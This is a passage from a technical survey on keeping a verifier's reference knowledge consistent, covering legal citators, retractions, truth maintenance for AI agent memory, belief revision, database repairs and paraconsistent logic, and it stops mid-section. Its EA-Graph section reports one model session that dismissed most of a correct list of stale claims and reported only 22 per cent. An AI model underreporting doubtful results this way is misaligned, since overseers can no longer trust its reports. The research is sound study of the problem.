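In common-law countries, judges follow earlier decisions, so a ruling can lose its force years later when a court overrules a decision that the ruling relied on. Services called citators track how later decisions treat earlier ones. The main American ones are Shepard's from LexisNexis, KeyCite from Thomson Reuters and BCite from Bloomberg Law. Their editors label each link between two decisions with a term such as "overruled by", "criticized by" or "distinguished by". "Distinguished by" means the later court found that the earlier ruling did not fit the facts of its case.

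Thomson Reuters' *Be confident your case is built on good law* explains why these labels are not enough. Suppose Case A relies on Case B for a point of law, and Case C overrules Case B without mentioning Case A. Case B gets a red flag, but Case A gets no negative label. KeyCite therefore puts an "Overruling Risk" icon on Case A. According to Thomson Reuters' *KeyCite Overruling Risk*, the icon also appears beside the paragraphs most at risk. A truth maintenance system would determine whether Case A still stands, but the icon only signals that a lawyer should check. This is sensible because another decision may support the same point.

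In the most detailed measurement of citators' errors, from 2018, the law librarian Paul Hellyer examined 357 links that at least one of the three citators had labelled negative. Shepard's missed or wrongly described 33 per cent of them, KeyCite 38 per cent and BCite 72 per cent, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026). All three labelled the treatment negative in only 53 of the links. Because the sample includes only links that at least one citator had labelled negative, it leaves out any problem that all three missed, and the rates do not give the chance that a randomly chosen decision has the wrong flag.

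One wrong label can lead to others. LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019) reports that Hellyer's sample included four decisions that the US Supreme Court later overruled. Each citator misdescribed at least one of these, and one misdescribed three. Hellyer also traced how such mistakes passed to other links. If a citator labels an overruled decision as merely "distinguished", a program that looks for cases at risk will not follow that link.

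More recent figures come from companies with a stake in the answer. LexisNexis (2026) compared 1,000 cases and found that Shepard's and KeyCite identify reversed or overruled decisions at nearly identical rates. Those rates don't show whether the two services flag the same decisions, or the right ones. A product manager at Filevine, a competitor, gave a single example of his own choosing, a decision with 28 negative treatments on Westlaw, which uses KeyCite, and 13 on Lexis, with an overlap of about 41 per cent. That overlap is consistent with 12 shared opinions out of 29, which would mean that Westlaw had all but one of the opinions on Lexis and 16 others.

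Citators also miss conflicts between decisions that never cite each other. Filevine's citator tries to find these conflicts by searching for passages with similar reasoning as well as following citations, then uses language models to describe them. It analyzes whichever passage the user highlights, so a lawyer who checks one holding may not learn that a court reversed the same decision on a different holding, as Legal Tech Monitor notes.

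Language models could also take over the editors' labelling. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested four models on 239 of Hellyer's links, giving them the paragraphs in which the later decision discusses the earlier one. The best accuracy was 79.1 per cent with five broad categories and 67.7 per cent with the citators' finer labels. But with the broad categories, a program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65 per cent, because that answer was acceptable for 156 of the links. The best model on the broad categories found 21 of the 30 links that showed the earlier decision to be invalid, and wrongly put four other links in that group. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better, but a working system would also have to find the relevant paragraphs itself.

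### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a scientific paper, it attaches a notice to that paper. The papers that cite it don't change, and neither do copies of the retracted paper downloaded earlier. A verifier that uses a stored collection of papers will therefore keep treating the retracted findings as evidence unless its maintainers check for retractions separately.

The language model inside the verifier is unlikely to notice that an article has been retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. GPT OSS 120B wrongly answered no for 82 per cent of the articles, Gemma 3 27B for 84 per cent and DeepSeek R1 72B for 88 per cent. When a model did identify a retraction, the reason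 it gave was often wrong, even if detailed. False reports of retraction were rare, with only 28 for 34,070 sound articles when the test used titles and abstracts.

A verifier can easily handle a retracted paper by checking a current list of retractions each time it uses the paper, but papers that cite it are harder to handle. The conclusions of a review of forty trials may hold without one of them, while those of a study that reused the retracted data may not, yet both list the retracted paper in their references in the same way.

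### Spreading a change along links

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply truth maintenance to the memory of AI agents, which consists of short notes in ordinary language. A "supports" link runs from a note to a claim, and a "used by" link from a claim to a decision. Each note has one of four states instead of the label IN or OUT, and the system never deletes a note.

Suppose the memory holds r1, c and the stock plan s, with a "supports" link from r1 to c and a "used by" link from c to s. News then arrives that the regulator has lowered the maximum to 20 mg. PACMI proceeds as follows:

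1. It adds the news to the graph, marks every note "active" and selects up to six existing notes that most resemble the news.
2. A language model classifies how the news relates to each selected note. The options are duplicate, refinement, update, contradiction, compatible in time and unrelated. Fixed rules then constrain its answers. Only an update or a contradiction can replace a note directly, and a note that depends on another note is left for the next step.
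3. The news updates r1, so r1 becomes "superseded". The program then follows the links outward from r1. Any note it reaches through a "supports" link becomes "needs verification", and any it reaches through a "used by" link becomes "historical only". If several routes lead to one note, the note takes whichever state is lowest in the table below.
4. When somebody asks a question, the program ranks the notes by relevance, date and state, and passes the top five to the model that writes the answer.
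5. A separate check looks for questions that assume a superseded fact, such as "Since the limit is 40 mg, how many tablets is that?" If it finds one, it adds the old and new facts to the model's prompt.

| State | Meaning | In the example | Change to search score for a question about the present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Can support a current answer | The new limit of 20 mg | +0.12 |
| Needs verification | Depends on something that changed | c | +0.04 |
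| Historical only | Kept mainly for questions about the past | s | −0.10 |
| Superseded | Newer evidence has replaced it | r1 | −0.22 |

The procedure ignores whatever else supports a note. Here c and s should both stand because of r3. Marking c for a check does little harm, but PACMI would also treat a valid stock plan as history.

The experiment could not expose this fault because the links in every case formed the same chain of three notes, with no alternative support. The researchers supplied the links by hand. Each of the 100 cases had six notes, one piece of news and three questions. One question was about the present, one assumed an outdated fact and one was about the past.

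PACMI got 3 of the 300 questions wrong. The best alternative, which links related notes but does not track whether they are still valid, got 29 wrong. The whole difference came from questions that assumed an outdated fact. Without the check in step 5, PACMI's errors on those 100 questions rose from 3 to 50. Without special treatment for questions about the past, its accuracy on those questions fell from 100 to 36 per cent, which is consistent with the damage that deleting records did in StaleBench.

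Removing the spreading in step 3 had a smaller effect, raising errors from 3 to 11. If spreading made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 6 per cent of the time (p = 0.0574), so this is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. With these totals, the test gives that p-value only if the two versions failed on entirely different questions, so the version without spreading correctly answered all three questions that the full system got wrong.

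This is weak evidence either for or against spreading. With six old notes and room for five search results, the search almost always returned the news itself, and the model could work out the consequences. In a reference of 100,000 records, the search could easily return c without the news that undermines it. A more serious limit is that somebody has to supply the links. Wang and colleagues call deriving them from raw text an unsolved problem, and they did not test what happens when some links are missing or wrong.

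### Separate grades for evidence and freshness

Dependencies are easier to find in software than in ordinary text, because a program can often determine from the code which values a calculation uses. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) uses this to track what AI coding agents have already checked. When an agent verifies a claim about how software behaves, the system stores a hash of every value and piece of logic the check relied on. A hash is a short code computed from the content, and it changes when the content does. The system can later recompute the hashes to find which claims need rechecking.

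Every stored fact has an evidence grade ("unknown", "partial" or "proven") and a freshness grade ("fresh" or "stale"). A conclusion drawn from several facts takes the lowest evidence grade among them. But if any of those facts is stale, the system withholds the conclusion and lists what has changed. Nothing a language model proposes can be stored as "proven" until a fixed procedure or a direct observation confirms it.

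A single confidence score would not show whether the evidence is unreliable or out of date, and these problems need different fixes. If r1 comes from a blurred photograph of the current label, the maintainers need better evidence. If it comes from a certified copy of last year's label, they need this year's label, however reliable the old copy is.

The system also distinguishes claims that a change affects from claims that are "unprovable", meaning that something they relied on has changed and the new content is unavailable. For example, if the regulator has announced a revised label for drug D but has not yet published it, the right verdict on "the maximum is 40 mg" is "not enough information".

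To test the system, the researchers generated seven artificial codebases with 96 behaviours each, changed some of the underlying values and withheld others. An agent then had to report which of its earlier claims still held, using either the stored hashes, written notes recording that each behaviour had passed, or no record. For the smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the median F1 score was 1.00 with hashes, 0.27 with notes and 0.29 with no record. The larger Claude Sonnet 5 scored 1.00, 0.97 and 1.00, because it could usually reconstruct the old values from the software it was maintaining. In one Haiku session, the system returned the correct list of doubtful claims, but the model dismissed most of them in its reasoning and reported only 22 per cent.

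The experiment did not cover the lower evidence grades or conclusions that take several steps. The refusal rule therefore has some support for direct checks, but the rule about the lowest evidence grade is still only a proposal.

The study also measured how precise a stored reason needs to be. Flagging every behaviour that used a changed file would have selected about 88 of the 96, when only about 17 were affected. A verifier that stores a whole Wikipedia article as the reason for a verdict has the same problem, because any edit to the article would trigger a recheck. Storing only the sentence it relied on would avoid most of these rechecks, although an edit that merely rewords the sentence would still change the hash.

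If a check relied on a value that nobody recorded in the list of dependencies, hashes will not reveal when that value changes. For software, Hsu and colleagues propose comparing the recorded list with a separate list of the values that the code reads, but ordinary prose has no such second list.

### Checking a statement against withdrawn premises

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extracts links between claims from long conversations in ordinary language. A language model classifies each remark as one or more of eight operations, which include observing something and proposing, supporting or revising a hypothesis. A conventional program uses these labels to maintain a map of the conversation that records each claim's status (active, weakened, abandoned or resolved) and the claims it rests on.

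To check a new statement, the program starts from the matching claim α in the map and follows the links back through everything it rests on. Write Dep\*(α) for the set containing α and all the claims it reaches, and S for the set of claims that are active or resolved. The statement passes if and only if

Dep\*(α) ⊆ S

A statement fails if any premise in its chain has been abandoned or if it has no matching claim. When somebody withdraws a premise, the program follows the links in the other direction and lists every claim that depends on it, directly or indirectly. The researchers prove that this list contains all the recorded dependents and nothing else. Both searches take time at most proportional to the size of the map, and neither needs a language model.

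The guarantee covers only recorded links. If the language model fails to record that c rests on r1, withdrawing r1 leaves c in good standing without violating the theorem. The accuracy of this first step, recording the links, therefore matters most, and it depends on how explicitly people say they have changed their minds. In a test with explicit edits, GPT-4o registered 4,355 of the 4,361 steps that removed a premise the conclusion rested on. In a scripted conversation between three engineers, the best of four models classified the remarks with an F1 score of 0.91. Its score was 0.83 on the four turns that changed a claim's standing or introduced a new possibility.

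Getting the links is harder than following them. Given the correct links in 64 scenarios, the program always found exactly the steps that a withdrawal affected. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it read only the relevant chain of steps, and 61 when it read the full 51,000-token document. The program is faster, taking under a microsecond per withdrawal in a conversation of 2,000 turns.

The check is also too strict about claims with more than one source of support. The map keeps one list of supports for each claim, and the check requires all of them to stand. If the list for c contains both r1 and r3, withdrawing r1 makes the check reject c. The map treats separate assertions of a sentence as separate claims, so maintainers could get the effect of the separate justifications J1 and J2 by recording c twice, once resting on r1 and once on r3. The verifier would then have to try both copies before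 rejecting a statement.

Even so, the map improves answers when evidence has changed. On a benchmark of numbered facts with explicit replacements, five models answered 64 to 74 per cent of the questions that required combining facts, compared with 4 to 13 per cent using ordinary retrieval. The gain was much smaller on long, open-ended conversations, where a language model had to extract everything from the text. On questions whose evidence had later changed, the average score was 0.249 with the map and 0.202 with retrieval. When none of the evidence had changed, the scores were almost equal (0.347 and 0.353). The conversations are closer than the numbered facts to what a verifier would face with a collection of documents.

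### Asking a language model what still stands

If nobody has recorded the links, a verifier can still show a language model the evidence, tell it which evidence was withdrawn, and ask whether the conclusion still holds. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested how well this works in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, using ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

In the simplest task, the model chooses one of three candidates. The rule is to pick the candidate with priority or, if none has priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The model picks B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again. B is still the right choice because it has the highest score. In other versions, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

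All ten models answered the first question correctly every time. After the withdrawal, they kept a still-justified answer only 46.7 per cent of the time, but correctly changed an unjustified one 93.1 per cent of the time. The researchers ran similar tests on bAbI, which involves tracking changing situations, and on two sets of logic problems, FOLIO and ProofWriter. They also repeated each test with the model writing brief reasoning before its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

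| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay: direct | Answer should stay: with reasoning | Answer should change: direct | Answer should change: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

On three of the four tasks, models that answered directly were better at abandoning a conclusion than at keeping one. Written reasoning helped on every task, but many errors remained. In some, the model treated a candidate's loss of priority as a reason to exclude it, then picked the better of the other two. It treated withdrawing a sentence as asserting its opposite, but contraction depends on the difference between the two.

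Instructing the models to review the remaining evidence helped little. Across five of the models and all four tasks, it raised the share of justified answers they kept by an average of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a general request to be accurate. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, raised it by 31.5 to 53.2 points depending on the task. Little of this gain carried over to other tasks, as models trained only on choosing candidates improved by 2.0 to 6.0 points on the other three. Such training could benefit a verifier for a single field if its maintainers have enough examples from that field.

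Suppose 50 of a verifier's past verdicts relied on a record that the maintainers have withdrawn, and 40 of them have other support. At the rates for choosing a candidate, a model answering directly would drop about 21 of the 40 sound verdicts and 9 of the 10 unsound ones. With written reasoning, it would drop about 10 sound verdicts and the same number of unsound ones as before. Either way, most of its decisions to drop a verdict would be wrong and nearly all of its decisions to keep one would be right, so maintainers could accept the verdicts it keeps and recheck those it drops. The bAbI results show that this pattern does not hold for every kind of question, and the strongest current models, which are far larger than these ten, may make fewer such errors.

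It is probably safer not to mention the withdrawal to the model. In the experiment, the withdrawn statement and the model's earlier answer both stayed in the conversation. A verifier can instead remove r1 from the reference, search again and give the model only the new results, which include r3 but no notice of withdrawal that the model could misread. This does not help with questions the model would get wrong anyway, since the ten models got only 53 to 63 per cent of the logic problems right before any withdrawal.

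## When the reference contradicts itself

Maintainers can withdraw a wrong record only if they know which one it is. Often they know only that two records disagree. Suppose r1 gives drug D's daily limit as 40 mg and r2 gives it as 20 mg, and leave the special licence r3 aside. The two records do not conflict by themselves, because a drug could have one limit for adults and another for children. They conflict once the reference also contains the rule that a drug has at most one limit:

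∀d, x, y: ¬[limit(d, x) ∧ limit(d, y) ∧ x ≠ y]

Database researchers call such a rule an integrity constraint. *Prioritized Repairing and Consistent Query Answering in Relational Databases* (Staworko, Chomicki and Marcinkowski, 2009) defines a database as inconsistent if it breaks any of its constraints, and a conflict as a set of records that together break one.

A conflict can involve more than two records. In an example from *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025), one Wikipedia article dates the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC. Another states that this sentence is on a seal impression from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen, and a third dates that impression to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century. A reader needs all three articles to be sure that something is wrong.

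### Contradictions that are only apparent

Many pairs of records that seem to conflict can both be true, some because they describe different times. Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy (2026), in *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs*, found a Wikipedia table that dated the season finale of the series *Designated Survivor* to May 2018, while Wikidata dated it to June 2019. Wikipedia's date was for the second season and Wikidata's was for the third.

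Other pairs use different definitions. Dakar's elevation is 22 m in Wikipedia and 10 m in Wikidata, perhaps because the figures are for different points in the city. Others concern different people with the same name. Wikipedia mentions a Jonathan Browning born in 1859 and has an article on his father, also named Jonathan Browning, who was born in 1805. All the automatic systems that Semnani and colleagues tested often confused people or things with the same name.

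A difference in rounding can also look like disagreement. Cappa, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables*, list the death rate for climbers on K2 as 29.5 per cent in the Chinese edition, 26.5 in the Italian and 26.4 in the German. They calculated the German figure from 80 deaths in 302 ascents, which is 26.5 per cent when rounded, so only the Chinese figure really differs.

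Even when a difference is real, its cause may be unclear. Cappa and colleagues found Mount Everest's height given as 8,849 m in one edition and 8,848 m in another, and attributed the difference to the mountain's growth of about 2 mm a year. At that rate, the mountain would take 500 years to grow a metre. A new measurement or different rounding is a more likely cause, which would make the change a revision rather than an update.

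If two records agree on the subject, the property, the period and the definition but give different values, at least one is wrong. If they differ on any of these, the maintainers should add the missing detail, such as "for adults", and keep both.

### Why everything follows from a contradiction

The proof that every sentence follows from a contradiction in classical logic is short. With the two limits for drug D, it takes four steps:

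1. The limit is 40 mg (from r1).
2. The limit is not 40 mg (from r2 and the rule that a drug has at most one limit).
3. The limit is 40 mg or drug E cures malaria (from step 1, because an "or" sentence is true if either half is).
4. Drug E cures malaria (from steps 2 and 3, because one half of the "or" sentence is false).

Any other sentence could replace the one about malaria. Logicians call this "explosion", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) traces the argument to William of Soissons in the twelfth century.

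A retrieval-based verifier compares each claim with a few passages and derives nothing else from them, so it doesn't explode. Conflicting limits for drug D don't affect its verdicts on drug E, but its verdict on D depends on which record it finds. It supports the claim "the limit is 40 mg" if the search returns only r1 and refutes it if the search returns only r2. Many verifiers also stop searching once they find support. One claim in FEVEROUS, a set of test claims for fact-checkers that use Wikipedia, concerns a French nobleman who received a title in 1515. A Wikipedia table wrongly dates the title 23 years earlier, but a verifier that stopped at the first supporting article would never reach the table.

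Even when a verifier finds both conflicting records, their order can decide its verdict. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six open-weight models 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web document that supported the right answer and one that contradicted it. Mean accuracy was 82.5 per cent with the correct document first and 71.4 per cent with it second. Depending on the model, reversing the order changed 11.4 to 25.2 per cent of answers. Accuracy was 82.4 per cent with no documents, so the contradictory pair gave no benefit even in the better order.

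These models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and had to answer yes or no. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) also found that early text has a disproportionate influence when documents conflict. But in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), the effect varied widely between models and was generally smaller for those trained to reason at length. Order effects may therefore shrink as models improve. Even so, a model that ignores order has no basis for choosing between 40 mg and 20 mg from the two records alone.

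### How often Wikipedia contradicts itself

Semnani and colleagues built CLAIRE, a system in which a language model searches Wikipedia for passages that contradict a given fact. It alternates between searching and judging, so it can use what it finds to choose the next search, and it can check whether similar names belong to different people. It then scores how likely the fact is to be inconsistent, from 0 to 1, and a person makes the final decision.

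Semnani and colleagues drew 700 facts at random from a snapshot of English Wikipedia dated 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and people confirmed that 23, or 3.3 per cent of the sample, contradicted something else in Wikipedia. The researchers call 3.3 per cent a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed contradictions among the other 656 facts, but this bound doesn't account for sampling error. The margin of error is 1.7 percentage points at 99 per cent confidence, which would allow a rate as low as 1.6 per cent.

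The figure also doesn't measure the share of facts that are wrong. When two facts conflict, one of them may be right, and an error that appears in only one place may not conflict with anything.

Contradictions also affect the tests that developers use to compare verifiers. Semnani and colleagues used the same method on FEVEROUS and found that other passages in Wikipedia contradicted 7.3 per cent of the claims labelled as supported. A verifier that found one of those passages and answered "refuted" would be marked wrong, even though it had read its evidence correctly.

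To study these contradictions, the researchers assembled WikiCollide, a set of 955 human-labelled Wikipedia facts, 331 of them inconsistent. More than half of these inconsistencies (54.7 per cent) were numerical, and many of those were off by one, often in a date. Some require arithmetic to notice. For example, one article gives the architect Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, while another gives his birth date as February 1902. A further 10.6 per cent came from different definitions of a term, so some of them would be only apparent contradictions under the strict test above.

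Automatic detection is still weak. On the test half of WikiCollide, CLAIRE without human help reached an AUROC of 75.1 per cent, which means it scored a random inconsistent fact above a random consistent one about three times in four. A simpler system that searched once and judged all the evidence together reached 73.0 per cent. The test is harder than everyday use because the researchers first removed facts for which a quick search found no sign of a contradiction. The result also comes from a single run with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may do better.

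CLAIRE is probably more useful as an assistant. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes looking for contradictions in one article with CLAIRE and 30 minutes on another with whatever other tools they liked. They found 64.7 per cent more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE, and seven reported feeling more confident. Eight people are too few for a precise estimate. The articles also came from a pool of ten that the researchers already knew contained several contradictions, so an editor checking ordinary articles would find fewer.

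Later work has not produced a comparable rate. Wei and colleagues took 2,870 questions with answers in Wikipedia tables or related text and turned them into Wikidata queries. With their largest model, 61.4 per cent of the Wikidata answers they analysed did not fully match Wikipedia's. This is not a contradiction rate, because a third of the mismatches were differences in detail, such as a year against a full date, and most of the rest fell into a category that mixes real conflicts with badly written queries. One such query returned the name of the player who set a record, where Wikipedia gave the record itself, 554 yards.

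### Four remedies for two limits

Suppose r1 is a March entry from the regulator's website and r2 is a November entry from a wholesaler's catalogue. The verifier has to check two claims, "40 mg is permitted" and "D has a limit". The table gives the verdicts under four remedies, two of which have two versions.

| Remedy | "40 mg is permitted" | "D has a limit" | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep what holds in every repair | Not enough information | Supported | No verdict on any disputed value |
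| Prefer the regulator | Supported | Supported | Wrong whenever the ranking is |
| Prefer the later record | Refuted | Supported | Wrong if the later record is a mistake or an old copy |
| Merge by counting contradicted records | Not enough information | Supported | Copies of a record can decide the verdict |
| Merge by the smallest worst gap in mg | Refuted | Supported | Gives a limit of 30 mg, which is in neither record |
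| Use four truth values | Both | Supported, or both | Some ordinary inferences no longer work |

### Keeping what holds in every repair

A repair is a consistent subset of the reference's records that would become inconsistent if any other record from the reference were added. Here the repairs are {r1} and {r2}, which the assumption-based system described earlier would also keep separate. A claim is supported if it holds in every repair, and refuted if its negation holds in every repair. *Answer Sets for Consistent Query Answering in Inconsistent Databases* credits this approach to Arenas and others in 1999.

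"40 mg is permitted" is true in {r1} and false in {r2}, so the verdict is "not enough information". The verifier can still support "D has a limit" and "20 mg is permitted", which are true in both, and refute "60 mg is permitted", which is false in both. If the maintainers had deleted both records to be safe, the verifier could not have settled any of these last three claims.

The method involves no guessing, but one stray record can block an answer that many others support. If nine hospitals list 40 mg and one lists 20 mg, there are still two repairs, so the verifier gives no verdict. At the rates that Semnani and colleagues measured, a Wikipedia-based verifier that abstained on every known contradiction would lose only a few per cent of its verdicts. For drug doses, that loss seems well worth accepting.

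Computing the answer can be harder. If 50 drugs each have two limits, there are 2⁵⁰ repairs, more than a million billion. To check a claim about drug D, the verifier needs only D's two records. But Staworko and colleagues note that the problem is coNP-complete for claims that some combination of linked records exists, even with a single constraint like the one on limits.

### Preferring some repairs

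Maintainers often have a reason to favour one record over another. Staworko and colleagues use such preferences to discard some repairs, then accept only what is true in every remaining repair. If maintainers rank the regulator above the wholesaler, only {r1} remains, so 40 mg is permitted. If they prefer the later record, only {r2} remains, so 40 mg is not permitted.

Both rules are reasonable, but they lead to opposite verdicts. Preferring the later record is right if the regulator lowered the limit and its website is out of date, but wrong if the wholesaler copied an old leaflet in November. If the records had reliable dates for when each limit applied, they might not conflict. How far to trust each source is a separate problem.

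A preference can also settle more than its author intended. In an example adapted from Staworko and colleagues, a database lists Mary as managing IT for $40,000 and PR for $50,000, and Ken as managing IT for $60,000 and PR for $50,000. Each person can manage only one department, and each department can have only one manager. One repair puts Mary in PR and Ken in IT, and the other does the reverse. The user believes that people who change jobs don't take pay cuts, and so prefers the higher-paid record for each person. This selects the first repair and gives IT to Ken, although the user expressed no preference between Mary and Ken for that job.

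Under global optimality, one repair beats another if every record it drops is replaced by one that is preferred to it. The repair with Mary managing PR and Ken managing IT then wins, so each department has a definite manager. Pareto optimality is stricter and requires every new record to be preferred to every record it replaces. Mary's and Ken's records are not comparable, so both repairs survive and the managers remain undecided. Pareto optimality is more cautious, and a program can quickly check whether a given repair qualifies. The same check is coNP-complete under global optimality.

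### Merging sources by distance

Belief merging starts from the sources instead of the conflicts. The standard framework, by Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez, takes a list of sources and the constraints the result must satisfy. It measures how far each possible world is from each source, combines those distances into a score for that world, and keeps the worlds with the lowest score.

The result depends on how one measures and combines the distances. The simplest measure counts the records that a world contradicts. Another measures each gap in milligrams and combines the gaps by taking either their sum or the larger one.

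| Possible limit | Records contradicted | Gap from r1 | Gap from r2 | Sum of gaps | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mg | 1 | 0 mg | 20 mg | 20 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg | 2 | 10 mg | 10 mg | 20 mg | 10 mg |
| 20 mg | 1 | 20 mg | 0 mg | 20 mg | 20 mg |

Counting contradicted records leaves 40 mg and 20 mg tied. A world with no limit contradicts both records and drops out, so "D has a limit" is supported and "40 mg is permitted" gets no verdict. Minimising the sum of the gaps in milligrams leaves every value from 20 to 40 mg tied. Minimising the larger gap selects 30 mg, and the verifier would then refute both records in favour of a dose nobody has approved. A compromise makes sense between two thermometer readings, whose errors may cancel out, but not between two versions of a label. Both milligram measures also need "D has a limit" as a fixed constraint, because the gap between 40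 mg and no limit can't be measured in milligrams.

Under the framework's fairness postulate, when two sources each satisfy the constraints, the merged result must be compatible with both or neither. Merging r1 and r2 alone therefore cannot favour either record, although the postulate does allow 30 mg, which matches neither. If another catalogue lists 20 mg, that value contradicts one record and 40 mg contradicts two, so the verifier refutes "40 mg is permitted". The method based on all repairs would still abstain. Counting sources helps if the catalogues got their figures independently, but if one copied the other, the same mistake counts twice, and an attacker could exploit this by adding copies.

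### A truth value for "both"

The remedies so far require somebody to identify the conflict or compare the sources. The philosopher Nuel Belnap considered a computer that draws conclusions from a large store of data containing contradictions nobody has found. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no general procedure can find them all, so the computer should use a paraconsistent logic, which stops hidden contradictions from producing false answers.

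Belnap's logic records support for a sentence separately from support against it, much as a truth maintenance system keeps separate labels for a claim and its negation. The four possible combinations become truth values: true only, false only, both, and neither. Negation swaps the two kinds of support. "A or B" has support for it if there is support for either part, and support against it only if there is support against both.

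The proof about malaria now fails at its last step. Because "the limit is 40 mg" has the value "both", the step's premises, "the limit is 40 mg or drug E cures malaria" and "the limit is not 40 mg", have support, but its conclusion, "drug E cures malaria", has none. The contradiction therefore doesn't spread to unrelated claims. The verdict on "40 mg is permitted" is "both", which alerts the maintainers to a conflict that "not enough information" would hide.

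The verdict on "D has a limit" depends on how the verifier works it out. Each record implies the sentence and neither denies it, so a verifier that checks the records one at a time returns "supported". But a verifier could also read the sentence as "the limit is 40 mg, or 20 mg, or some other value". Then r2 counts against 40 mg, r1 counts against 20 mg, and each counts against every other value, so the sentence also comes out as "both".

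The logic also gives up an ordinary inference, even where there is no conflict. From "exactly one of D and E is licensed" and "D is licensed", it cannot conclude that E is not licensed, because "D is licensed" might also have support against it. *Repairing Inconsistent Databases* describes how to avoid both problems by considering only the assignments that use "both" as little as possible. For drug D, only one of the two limits needs that value. Giving it to 40 mg corresponds to the repair that drops r1, and giving it to 20 mg corresponds to the one that drops r2. Either way, "D has a limit" is simply true, and the inference about licences works again.

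A verifier built on a language model can also offer a fourth verdict, "conflicting", but the model may not use it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested models on 150 claims whose evidence the dataset's annotators had labelled as conflicting. When the only choices were "supports", "refutes" and "not enough information", Claude Haiku 4.5 chose "supports" or "refutes" for 84 per cent of the claims. Four newer models were also given "conflicting" as a choice, but with neutral instructions they still took a side on 59 to 64 per cent. The rates fell to between 21 and 48 per cent when the instructions strongly encouraged the fourth verdict and included three worked examples of it.

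Two of the four models often detected the conflict even when they had taken a side. Xu asked each model separately whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. On claims they had decided correctly, they answered yes only 8 and 12 per cent of the time, respectively. The check was unreliable for the other two models. Nobody independently confirmed the annotators' labels, so some of the 150 conflicts may not be real.

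A verifier could therefore ask the model in a separate step whether the reference contradicts itself, then use a fixed rule to turn the answer into a verdict instead of leaving the verdict to the model. That would still miss about a third of these cases. For records like r1 and r2, a program can find the conflict without a language model by checking the constraint directly.

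## Deciding which reports to believe

Maintainers can prevent some contradictions and errors by checking a report before deciding whether to add it to the reference. Under the standard theory of belief revision, they could not reject a report, because the theory's success postulate requires new information to enter the belief set, whatever its source.

Suppose the reference gives drug D's limit as 40 mg, and somebody forges a regulator's notice giving it as 400 mg. The success postulate requires the reference to accept 400 mg, and the consistency postulate then requires it to drop 40 mg. The verifier now supports a tenfold overdose. If the regulator repeats that the limit is 40 mg, the reference changes back, but only until the forger sends another notice. Hunter and Booth (2023) point out in *Joint Trust for Belief Revision* that the success postulate makes sense for infallible information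 but not for reports from somebody who might be mistaken.

### Limits on what a report may say

Credibility-limited revision, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, uses a set C of credible sentences:

K?φ = K∗φ if φ is in C, and K?φ = K if it is not.

Selective revision can accept part of a report. It applies a function f that weakens the report, and then revises by what is left:

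K∘φ = K∗f(φ), where f(φ) follows logically from φ.

David Makinson's screened revision protects a core of existing beliefs and rejects any report that contradicts them. *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023) adds a middle level of credibility. A report at this level is not accepted, but the belief that contradicts it is removed.

| Operation | Effect of the forged notice of 400 mg |
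|---|---|
| Standard revision | 400 mg replaces 40 mg. |
| Credibility-limited revision | 40 mg stays, provided that C excludes the notice. |
| Screened revision | 40 mg stays, provided that it belongs to the core. |
| Two-level revision, with the notice at the middle level | The reference drops 40 mg and does not adopt 400 mg. |
| Selective revision, with the notice weakened to "D has a limit" | 40 mg stays, because the reference already implied the weaker sentence. |

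These limits have a large gap. *On Limited Non-Prioritised Belief Revision Operators with Dynamic Scope* (2021) uses a set of credible worlds in place of C, and accepts a report if it is true in at least one of them. The set must include every world consistent with the reference, so any report consistent with the reference gets in. If the reference has no record of drug F, a forged licence for F will be accepted. A forger who writes 60 mg instead of 400 mg may also get through, because the test checks only the report's content, not its source.

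### Limits on what a source can know

Booth and Hunter (2018), in *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision*, ask why anybody should accept a report from an untrusted source merely because it fits with current beliefs. In their model, the maintainers give each source a partition Π, which divides the possible states of the world into groups called cells. They trust the source to know which cell the actual state is in, but not to tell apart two states in the same cell. When the source reports φ, they widen the report to every cell it touches:

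Π[φ] = the union of all cells that contain at least one state where φ is true.

They then revise by the widened report in the ordinary way.

Suppose a hospital knows what is on its shelves but has no authority on licences. Its partition has two cells:

- D is in stock, whether licensed or not.
- D is out of stock, whether licensed or not.

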